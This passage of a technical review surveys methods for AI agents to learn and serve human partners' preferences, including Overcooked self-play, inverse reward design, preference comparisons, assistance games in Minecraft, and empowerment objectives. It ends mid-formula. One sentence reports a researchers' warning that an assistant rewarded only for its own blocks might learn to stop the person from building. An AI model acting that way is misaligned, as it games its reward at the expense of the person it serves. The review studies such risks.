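R(s, a) = log π(a|s).

For example, suppose a person standing between the two dispensers takes a tomato 80% of the time and an onion 20%. The reward is then log 0.8 = −0.22 for the tomato and log 0.2 = −1.61 for the onion. With the bonus for variety, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward, so it also takes the tomato 80% of the time and the onion 20%. For a partner who plans ahead, the reward in the proof also includes a correction for the value of the states each action leads to.

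The construction therefore starts from the behaviour that the reward is supposed to explain. A designer who knew what a person would do in every state could write this reward, but wouldn't need it, because the agent could train with that policy directly. The reward may also need a separate number for every action in every state, which a weighted list of six events usually can't express. So the lemma doesn't help the designer choose the events. It also doesn't cover people who change as they play, such as someone who stops leaving onions for the agent after it has ruined a soup.

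### Scores with scripted partners

Yu and colleagues first tested their agent with partners that follow simple scripts. They compared it with three agents trained with pools of partners that all pursued the task reward.

| Kitchen | What the partner does | Other three agents | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Only puts tomatoes in pots | 15.6 to 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots and serves | 164.8 to 180.4 | 234.6 |
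| Counter Circuit | Covers the counters with onions | 63.7 to 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Covers the counters with dishes | 53.0 to 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots and serves | 295.7 to 329.1 | 324.5 |

The result in the first row is about 14 soups per game instead of one. It depends partly on what the designers already knew about this kitchen. In Distant Tomato, the possible weights are 0, 10 and 20 for taking a tomato, and −5, 0 and 5 for taking an onion. The partner gets more for a tomato than for an onion in seven of the nine combinations and less in only one, so the random draw was likely to produce partners who like tomatoes.

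The designers also changed the agent's own reward in this kitchen. During the final training, it earned 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't already carrying one. It earned 5 for adding a tomato when doing so kept the soup valuable, and lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These terms reward the agent for helping to finish a tomato soup but penalize it for starting one. In the other kitchens the bonuses faded to zero, but here they faded only to half their original size, so they still affected the agent's goal at the end of training.

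This is very close to a hand-written human reward. The bonuses can't explain the whole result, because Yu and colleagues describe the same reward shaping for all the methods. The other agents trained with partners who made onion soup, so they would rarely have found a half-finished tomato soup to help with. But Yu and colleagues didn't test their method without the tomato bonuses, so we don't know how much the varied partners contributed on their own.

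### Scores and rankings with people

Yu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by helpfulness. Each volunteer then played 24 games, six with each agent, trying to score as many points as possible. The researchers slowed the agents down because people in earlier trials had felt they could contribute little alongside a much faster partner.

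The table averages the scores from the two starting positions.

| Kitchen | Best of the other three agents | Hidden-Utility Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330.3 | 327.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 188.5 | 187.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 135.7 | 156.6 |
| Distant Tomato | 335.9 | 318.8 |
| Many Orders | 323.5 | 382.5 |

The largest gain was in Many Orders, which has three pots. The other agents mostly ignored the middle pot, taking at most two soups from it per game, while the new agent took 5.6. In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, the new agent had the lowest average score of the four agents. Scores varied a lot from game to game, so this may be chance, but the large gain seen with the scripted partner did not appear. Onion soup is the best strategy in that kitchen, and the volunteers were trying to score as many points as possible.

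The rankings from free play are better evidence of helpfulness because people could play however they liked. Volunteers clearly preferred the new agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked one of the others above it. In Distant Tomato, they often called it the best partner despite its lower scores. It was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already contained some.

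Training with varied partners may help an agent simply by showing it more states, rather than by teaching it about preferences. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added to an agent's training the kinds of states it might reach with an unknown partner. They found that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar states, and concluded that the game is a poor test of coordination. An agent may fail, for example, just because it has never seen a pot with a tomato in it. Training with partners that have random rewards would fix that even if those rewards were nothing like what people want.

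### Who chooses the events

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "requires domain knowledge to design a suitable set of events". Some events are as simple as picking up an onion, but others depend on an analysis of the recipes. For example, a placement is "catastrophic" if the pot could have produced a valuable soup before the placement but can't afterwards. The designers also chose different weights for different kitchens. No event tracks whether the agent blocked its partner's way, which volunteers found most annoying when playing in Coordination Ring.

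The number of possible rewards also grows quickly with the number of events. The designers tried 36 of the 34,992 possible weight combinations for Distant Tomato, or about one in a thousand. Adding one more event with three possible weights would triple the total. Each partner has to be trained separately, and Yu and colleagues list the computation this requires as their other main limitation.

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses event-based rewards to create partners for testing agents. It always adds the task reward to the partner's own reward so that no partner sabotages the game, and it limits how many events can have a weight to rule out very strange behaviour. This keeps the partners plausible but leaves out people who don't care about the score. Wang and colleagues consider such rewards a convenient and efficient way to specify test partners, but someone still has to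 choose the events.

Researchers still choose events by hand. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) defines nine preferences, three in each of three categories, and trains one partner for each combination of likes and dislikes within a category, giving 3 × 2³ = 24 partners. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses 12 partners in three groups, with preferences about logistics, cooking and sourcing ingredients. Systematic combinations like these ensure that every listed preference appears in the pool, but they can't add one that the designers overlooked.

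### Partners proposed by a language model

A language model can take over part of this work. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a description of a game and asks it for many ways to play, such as being a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot. The model selects the best suggestions and writes a short program to play in each style. The same model checks recordings of the program's games against the description, and a second model suggests corrections. The designers do not need a list of events or weights.

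Teiletche and colleagues also compared these programs with partners from an earlier approach, SemDiv (2025), in which a language model writes a reward function for each description and a partner learns from it. Given the same descriptions, the programs behaved as described in 66% of games, compared with 43% for the partners trained on written rewards. In a foraging game, the figures were 61% and 13%. Describing a kind of person is evidently easier than writing a reward that produces that person's behaviour. Agents trained with the programs scored higher with new partners in all four games.

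Training with a few kinds of partner can make a large difference. In Overcooked, every agent trained with one or two kinds failed completely with at least one of the test partners. With three or more kinds, the average score with the hardest test partner rose to as much as 39 points, or about two soups. In the main comparison, agents trained with these programs averaged 31.2 points with their hardest partner, compared with 11.2 for the best of the older methods, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6.

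Teiletche and colleagues didn't include Hidden-Utility Self-Play in the comparison, and they tested only with scripted partners. The language model's output determines which behaviours count as plausible for a real player, and no human data confirm that they are. Designers still have to describe the game and decide what makes a suggestion good. They no longer have to anticipate every preference, but they depend on the model to generate the ones that matter.

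### A wish that earns no points

Both PopGen and Hidden-Utility Self-Play train the final agent on the task reward. The agent learns to adapt to its partner because that produces more soup. For example, it helps with a tomato soup because adding an onion would waste the pot. If a partner's preference has no effect on the score, training doesn't reward the agent for respecting it.

For example, a partner might enjoy serving the soup. Letting the partner serve takes a little longer, as in the coin scene, so an agent already holding the soup at the counter serves it itself. Training with a thousand partners who love serving would not change this, because the agent's reward does not include their enjoyment.

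The tests with scripted partners have the same limitation. When a partner covered the counters with dishes, Yu and colleagues' agent scored 78.5 and the others at most 57.2. These scores measure how much soup the pair served, so they show that the agent coped well with an unusual partner but don't measure whether it helped the partner do what it was trying to do.

Designers could add the partner's hidden reward to the agent's during training, since they drew the weights themselves. With enough weight on that reward, the agent would leave the serving to its partner. But loopholes in the hidden rewards would no longer be harmless. If the partner got points for taking dishes, for example, the agent would learn to help fill the kitchen with dishes. To prevent this, each random reward would have to describe something a person might want.

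### Six hundred and thirty people to care for

Hinckeldey and colleagues take this approach in Assistax, where the robot's reward includes each simulated person's own preferences. For each of the five tasks, they trained 630 simulated people, each together with its own robot. The people differ in their preferences, disabilities, and the habits they developed with their robots. The researchers then discarded those robots and kept the people as partners for new robots.

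In their main test, a new robot trained with five of these people and then worked with the other 625. To make the test hard, the researchers chose the five who cared most about speed, so the robot had little practice with people who cared more about force. Its returns fell significantly with the unfamiliar people, and almost all of the drop came from the part of the reward that scores their preferences. The robot could still do the tasks, but not the way these people wanted.

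The robot received each person's preferences as numbers, but it had not learned to act on combinations unlike those in its training. An agent therefore needs both to find out a person's preferences and to practice satisfying similar ones.

The drop became much smaller when the robot trained with more people or with a random selection of them. A random selection works well here because the people in training and in the test have preferences from the same ranges. The robot would still be unfamiliar with someone whose preferences fall outside those hand-set ranges.

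## Treating the partner's reward as unknown

Unlike the simulated people in Assistax, real people don't come with a list of their preferences, so an agent has to work out what they want from evidence. Researchers have used three kinds: the reward a designer wrote, people's choices between examples of behaviour, and what a person does while working with the agent.

### A written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat a hand-written reward as a clue to what its designer meant. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so the reward doesn't account for lava. If the robot later comes across lava and follows the reward literally, it may drive into it.

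Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces there)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β assumes a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. A true reward with a heavy penalty for lava and one with no penalty lead to the same behaviour on maps without lava. The robot therefore can't tell from the written reward which of the two is true, and it stays uncertain about lava.

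That uncertainty helps only if it affects the robot's plans. Suppose a shortcut across two squares of lava saves 4 points of travel, and each square might be worth +5, 0 or −10 with equal probability. The average is −1.67 per square, so the shortcut gains 0.67 points on average, and a robot that plans for the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case instead. Here the worst case is −20 for the two squares, so the robot goes around. In simulations, their robots entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

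Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid good things that its designer didn't foresee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. A robot carer might sensibly keep away from a bandage that its designers never considered, but it would also refuse to hold a patient's hand when the patient wanted it to.

The method also assumes that the written reward works in the situations its author considered. Many practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study failed to write such a reward, mostly because they graded each state on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled designers' mistakes as random, tested no human designers, and left systematic errors like this one for later work.

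### One reward for each situation

The same inference can make rewards easier to write. Designers usually adjust a single reward until it works in all their test environments, but a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner and colleagues asked people to write a separate reward for each environment. A program then treated each one as evidence and estimated a common reward that would explain them all.

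In one study, 30 people set weights for five grid maps. In another, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person, with separate weights for the person's head and torso. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a joint one, and participants rated it much easier. The separate rewards also led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, where regret is the return lost by not following the best path. Joint rewards still did worse when the same inference was applied to them, so dividing the reward itself helped.

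The advantage depended on the task. On the grid maps, it was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types, and the two methods did about equally well when each contained two or all five. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

Participants also didn't have to decide what good behaviour was, because the researchers showed them the path to reproduce. Someone writing a human reward would first have to find out how close the arm may pass to a person's head.

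### Learning from comparisons

Many people who can't put a weight on their preferences can still say which of two behaviours they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program fits a reward to many such choices and then trains an agent on it. The usual model of how people choose is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the person picks A half the time. If A's reward is 1 point higher, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points higher, 95% of the time.

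For example, suppose two cooks play two games. In game A they serve four soups, three of them served by the partner. In game B they serve five soups, one of them served by the partner. The designer assumes that the partner values each soup at 1 point, plus w points if the partner serves it. Then R(A) = 4 + 3w and R(B) = 5 + w, so R(A) − R(B) = 2w − 1. The designer starts with w = 0, and the formula gives a 27% chance that the partner prefers A.

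The partner chooses A. A standard learning rule now changes w so that this choice becomes more probable:

new w = 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.27) × 2 = 0.73

Here 0.5 is the learning rate, 1 − 0.27 measures how unexpected the choice was, and 2 is how much the difference in rewards grows when w rises by 1. With the new w, the formula gives a 61% chance of choosing A. If the partner had chosen B, the more likely choice, w would have fallen by only 0.27.

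Comparisons like this one address the problem of units. A w of 0.73 means that serving a soup is worth as much to the partner as 0.73 extra soups. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess how to convert the partner's enjoyment into team score, but did have to think of counting who serves.

The main drawback is the time people spend making comparisons. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls data collection a critical bottleneck, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls good preference data expensive and slow to collect. One remedy is to have a program choose the most informative pairs for people to compare. In the user study for *CRED* (2026), each person made only six comparisons per task, and the researchers then ran the inferred rewards on physical robots. They could show each robot's path as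 arrows on a picture because it moved alone.

### When the partner is in the recording

Comparisons take more effort when the behaviour being judged includes the partner's own play. If one game goes better than another, the agent may have helped more, or the partner may have improved with practice. To compare two agents fairly, a person has to play with both, preferably several times and in a varied order. An outside judge could watch recordings instead, and would see how many soups the pair served but not whether the partner felt rushed.

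Some preferences emerge only when people work with an agent. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and Karny (2025) had people work with several of five AI agents and then choose between them. People preferred agents that took account of their actions to agents that only maximised performance. The results also suggest that people like agents that let them contribute meaningfully to the team.

Collecting feedback during the work avoids a separate judging session, but the partner has to work and give feedback at the same time. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which real people gave feedback to robots. Half were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The robots generally needed training in simulation first because human feedback alone wasn't enough to produce good behaviour.

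They also ran a virtual reality experiment in which participants sorted crates while a robot carried the crates to and fro. Participants gave a thumbs up or down for whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group got a prompt after every third crate, and the other could rate the robot whenever they liked. These ratings of one robot's behaviour are not comparisons, but they show how much feedback a busy partner provides.

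| | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average number of ratings | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 93% | 78% |

Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes. Muslimani and colleagues' program fitted eight weights for Lunar Lander to 148 comparisons. Collecting 148 ratings here would take about 16 prompted sessions or 28 volunteered ones, roughly four to seven hours of work. Comparisons would take longer because each one needs two stretches of behaviour.

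The volunteered ratings were fewer but better reflected how safe people later said they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have drawn positive answers because they appeared just as the robot finished a delivery. A weakness of relying on volunteered ratings is that some people never give any. The researchers excluded four participants who gave no feedback. They also did not train a robot on the ratings.

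### Assistance games

A partner also reveals what they want simply by working. An assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a model of this situation. The person and the agent share one reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the agent's action a_R and the goal θ. Only the person knows θ. The agent starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these as it watches the person act. In Yu and colleagues' Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the partner also had a reward that the agent couldn't observe, but the agent pursued the task reward. In an assistance game, the hidden reward is the agent's reward too.

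Suppose a partner wants either tomato soup or onion soup, with equal probability. A cook who wants tomato soup reaches for a tomato 90% of the time, and one who wants onion soup does so 20% of the time, perhaps by mistake. The partner picks up a tomato. The probability that they want tomato soup is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 82%.

The agent has to decide whether to add a tomato itself. Adding the right ingredient is worth 4 points, ruining the soup loses 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability of tomato soup, adding a tomato is worth 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10. Asking loses 1 point for the interruption but reveals the goal, so it is worth 4 − 1 = 3.

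| What the agent has seen | Probability of tomato soup | Add a tomato | Do nothing | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| One tomato | 82% | 1.45 | 0 | 3 |
| Two tomatoes | 95% | 3.34 | 0 | 3 |

The agent should ask unless the probability is above about 93%. Waiting can be better than asking. After the partner takes one tomato, there is a 77% chance that the partner will take another, and the agent can then help for an expected 3.34 points. Otherwise, it can ask, which is worth 3 points. Waiting one step is therefore worth 3.26 points minus any points lost to the delay, so it beats asking if the delay loses less than 0.26 points.

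Uncertainty about the partner's reward can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains that if a robot is unsure what a person wants and treats being switched off as evidence, keeping the off switch can serve the robot's own objective. For example, if the partner grabs the agent's arm as it reaches for a tomato, the agent can infer that the tomato was probably wrong, which it couldn't learn if it were already certain what the partner wanted.

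### Building a house from an unknown plan

The soup example has two goals, and most earlier research on assistance games used about ten or fewer. The calculations become intractable as the number of goals grows, because the agent has to plan for everything it might learn. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found an approximate method that works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

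The task is based on the building game Minecraft. A person has to build a house from a plan the assistant can't see, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both players 1 point and each incorrect one loses them 1, no matter who makes it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant alongside a simulated person using PPO, the algorithm Gao and colleagues used. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the simulated person's actions, so the assistant had little clear evidence of which of its own actions helped.

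Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, and adding a training term for correct placements raised its share of the house to 7%. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only its own blocks could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. From the history of the game, a neural network predicts four things: which actions the assistant should consider, how much reward will follow, which type of block belongs in each position, and what the person will do next. A search then uses these predictions to simulate possible futures:

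1. It chooses an action for the assistant, favouring actions that did well in earlier simulations or that the network recommends and the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the next state and the expected reward, averaged over the possible goals.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a new situation, where it uses the network's estimate of future reward.
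5. It updates the value of every action along the way.

The assistant favours the actions that the search chose most often. For instance, if the network gives an empty position a 70% chance of being stone in the plan, 20% air and 10% wood, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the chance of stone were below 50%, the expected reward would be negative, so the assistant would do better to work elsewhere until the person's actions made the plan clearer.

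During training, the network learns to match the search's choices and to predict the true plan, which is known in simulation. With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, the assistant built 27% of the house. It did just as well without the search after training, so most of the benefit came from using the search in training.

### Comparing assistants in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants using methods that resemble the early stages of training a language model. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what a person would do next, much as a code-completion program predicts code. They then fine-tuned a copy of it to imitate an expert human assistant. The table shows results over many games with a more realistic simulated person.

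| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitating assistant had only nine recorded games with the expert to learn from. The researchers left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback because it doesn't suit a two-player task. A judge would have to compare single actions, such as moving left or moving up, but more than half of the assistant's actions are movements whose usefulness depends on what both players do later.

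Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varied orders. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, after a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove the others.

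This is good evidence that an agent can infer a detailed goal from a person's actions. But Laidlaw and colleagues supplied the rest of the reward, in which a block counts the same whoever places it. Someone who wanted to build the roof themselves could not express that in the plan, and the assistant would receive the full reward for finishing it first. Mayer and colleagues' results suggest that some people would mind the assistant doing this.

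### Correcting an assistant in one move

People can also choose their actions to show an agent what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study when a single action is enough. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

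Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability that the person wants both blocks at the side. It assumes that people simply build what they want without thinking about what the robot will infer. Someone who wants both blocks at the side always puts theirs there, while someone who wants the other shape does so half the time. If the person puts a block at the side, the probability rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

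The robot still assigns the other shape a higher probability, so it wrongly puts its block on top. The person couldn't have prevented this by putting their own block on top, because that would have made the robot certain of the other shape. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the shape the person wants, that probability rises to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, it stays below 50%, so the person can't get the shape they want however carefully they play.

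Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that assumes people anticipate how a simpler robot would interpret them. Someone who wants one block on top does better to put it there first, because that leaves no doubt about what they want. If the simpler robot sometimes makes mistakes, starting on top is worth about 1.76 points out of 2 with their standard settings, compared with 1.32 for starting at the side. A fully rational person with this goal would therefore always start on top, so if someone starts at the side, the robot becomes certain after one move that they want both blocks there.

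They prove that this is the best possible strategy for both players when each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. They tested the strategy only in calculations with simulated players, and it depends on people sending the signals. Suppose people who want one block on top, who make up 80% of cases, still start at the side half the time. The new robot then builds the wrong shape in 40% of all cases, twice as often as the simpler robot. It makes fewer mistakes than the simpler robot only if less than a quarter of these people start at the side. But a person who knows how the new robot interprets their moves can now get either shape.

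Sanneman and Shah (2021) point out in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that a person can teach an agent well only by keeping track of what it has inferred so far, which may be too difficult in some settings. They suggest that the agent should explain its current understanding. Practice might also help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which a person and an assistant can learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds, but the person has to follow the method too.

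### Possible goals and their probabilities

The designer of an assistance game still has to specify which goals are possible and how likely each one is. In Minecraft, both came from a collection of houses that people had built. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection, so the results don't show how well it would help someone build a bridge.

A goal that the designer leaves out starts with a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability by the likelihood of the evidence. If the designer lists only types of soup as possible goals, the agent will never learn that its partner wants to cook alone. An agent can give some kinds of help without such a list, such as keeping its partner's options open, but it needs one if it relies on inferring a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar limit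 for inverse reward design. If their robot saw terrain only as colour values, and its possible rewards were weighted sums of those values, probably none of those rewards would match what the engineer wanted.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that people may not have a single reward function to infer, because some values can't be measured on a common scale. This matters little when the goal is to build a house from a fixed plan, but more when a patient wants both to feed themselves and to keep their shirt clean, and has no settled view of how to trade one against the other. The Bradley-Terry formula would still produce a weight from the patient's choices, but that weight might depend mostly on which examples the designer showed them.

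### When the model of the person is wrong

An agent also needs a model of how people act on their goals, and errors in that model can make it confidently wrong. Suppose the cook who took two tomatoes is a beginner and the tomatoes are close at hand, so someone who wants onion soup takes a tomato 60% of the time instead of 20%. The correct probability of tomato soup is then 69%, and adding a tomato is worth −0.3. An agent that still assumes 20% calculates a probability of 95% and adds a tomato, although asking would have been worth 3.

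Agents often model people as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because they overlook a larger one further away. An agent that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the larger reward isn't worth much to them. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the irrational behaviour did. The irrational behaviour sometimes even made inference easier when the agent knew about it.

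An agent can also misjudge what options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly assess a cheaper one. An agent that assumes they properly assessed both will infer that they value flashy packaging. In the worst case, this error leads the agent towards the opposite of what the person wants.

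How accurate the model has to be depends on the type of error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that in the worst case even a tiny error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But the proof uses an artificial person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that the agent observes. Under a further condition, they prove a more reassuring result:

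expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The model's error is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities for each action are from the actual ones. The constant c describes how sharply an action's probability falls as the assumed reward moves away from the one that best explains it. Halving the model's error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The condition fails in some simple tasks, and the proof assumes that enough evidence would identify a single true reward.

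Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, with landing pads in different places. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An agent that assumes near-perfect play can mistake where they crashed for where they wanted to land. The agent's estimates of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more realistic.

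The Minecraft experiments also favour models based on real behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight simulated people, two of which had learned to build purely by maximising reward. Those two finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The assistants trained with them were the worst. The best simulated people combined planning with imitation of real players, and the version the researchers chose finished 26% in the same time. It needed only 18 recorded games from five people, but half of those games had to include a human assistant, because people act differently when they have help.

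Learning a reward from comparisons also depends on a model of the person. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that people's choices depend on what they think the agent can do, and that showing them a single video beforehand changed their choices significantly. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer that it keep its distance, and a program that fits a reward to that choice will infer that they dislike being touched.

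## Helping by widening the partner's options

An agent that guesses its partner's goal can guess wrong, but some help is useful whatever the goal is. Opening a door helps someone carrying a tray, whether they are heading for the kitchen or the garden. Some researchers have therefore trained agents to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can influence what happens next. This approach doesn't require a human reward or a list of likely goals.

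### Influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. It uses mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two things are the person's actions, A, and the state of the world some steps later, S′:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions. Two equally likely outcomes have an uncertainty of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The empowerment of the current state s is the largest value that the mutual information can take:

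E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among the possible sequences of T actions, so it describes what the person could influence, regardless of what they actually do.

Suppose the partner is in a room of four cells, and a locked door leads to five more. The partner can move one cell at a time or stay put, and T is long enough to reach every cell. Moves always work, so the partner's actions determine where it ends up, and the second term is zero. The first term is largest when every reachable cell is equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits with the door locked and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits with it open. An agent that maximises the partner's empowerment therefore opens the door, without needing to know which cell the partner wants.

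Outcomes that the partner can't control add nothing. A switch that always sets a lamp as intended gives 1 bit. If it works 90% of the time, it gives 0.53 bits. If the lamp comes on at random, the switch gives none, although both outcomes still occur.

In the coin scene from the first section, the partner has no influence over the coin if the agent takes it. If the agent makes way, the partner can take the coin or leave it, and that choice is worth up to 1 bit of empowerment. Rewarding the agent for its partner's empowerment therefore favours making way, which otherwise required a hand-designed human reward. But the agent earns this reward for giving its partner the choice, even if the partner never reaches the coin.

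### Doors, blocks and a moon landing

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) turned this idea into a method called Assistance via Empowerment. In its opening example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too narrow for the person, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. Opening B and C raises the person's empowerment, but opening A and D as well adds nothing.

They add empowerment to whatever other reward the agent has:

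R = R_original + c × E(s_H)

Here s_H is the person's state and c sets how much a bit of empowerment is worth in reward points.

They first tested it on a grid where a simulated person is surrounded by heavy blocks that only the agent can move. They compared it with agents that infer the person's goal. This table covers 100 trials in which the person started at the centre of the grid.

| Agent | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
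|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every possible cell | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

When goal inference failed, the agent had put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the agent no new evidence. An agent that raises the person's empowerment would move the block because that would open another cell. But with a short and correct list of goals, the inferring agent was almost twice as fast, so a designer who can write such a list should probably use goal inference.

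Calculating empowerment is too slow for an agent that has to learn while people play, so Du and colleagues also devised a faster proxy. The proxy simulates ten runs of random actions from each state and measures the variance of the final positions. Noise can also raise this variance. For example, a wheelchair that skids unpredictably ends up in more varied places, but its user has less control over it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

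Twenty people played Lunar Lander to test the proxy. A copilot shared the controls and earned a reward for landing between the flags, but it couldn't see where the flags were. Each person played 50 games with a copilot that also received the empowerment bonus and 50 with one that didn't. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the craft, which left the player free to steer. Players also rated their control higher with the bonus (4.7 versus 3.6 out of 7), but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

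Both copilots earned the game's own reward for landing, so the study supports adding empowerment to a task reward, not replacing one with it.

### Estimating influence from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, wanted a method that would work in larger environments. They use effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the influence of the actions the partner actually takes. For one action, it is the average of

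log [P(later state | current state, partner's action) / P(later state | current state)].

The agent's objective is the discounted sum of these averages over time. Three neural networks estimate the ratio by turning their inputs into lists of numbers:

1. φ represents the current state, the agent's action and the partner's action.
2. φ′ represents the current state and the agent's action only.
3. ψ represents a later state.

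The networks train on batches of recorded moments, each paired with a later state from the same game. They learn to make each moment's list match its own later state better than the other later states in the batch. After training, the product φ·ψ gives the logarithm of how much more likely a later state is than usual, up to a constant. The product φ′·ψ gives the same quantity without the partner's action. The agent's reward is the difference between the two products, which gives the ratio above.

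For example, a partner might add an onion or a tomato to an empty pot with equal probability, which determines the soup. The choice raises the probability of the resulting soup from 0.5 to 1, a ratio of 2, so the reward is 1 bit. If the agent has already filled the pot with onions, the partner cannot change the soup, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The agent therefore gets more reward by leaving the choice of soup to its partner.

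Dropping the maximum makes the measure easier to estimate but also makes it depend on how predictable the partner is. A partner who chooses tomatoes 90% of the time has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits in this kitchen, while one who always chooses tomatoes has zero, although both have the same control over the pot. Training the agent with partners who want different things reduces this problem because their choices vary.

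### A guarantee averaged over all goals

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment, E, and the partner's reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) × √E

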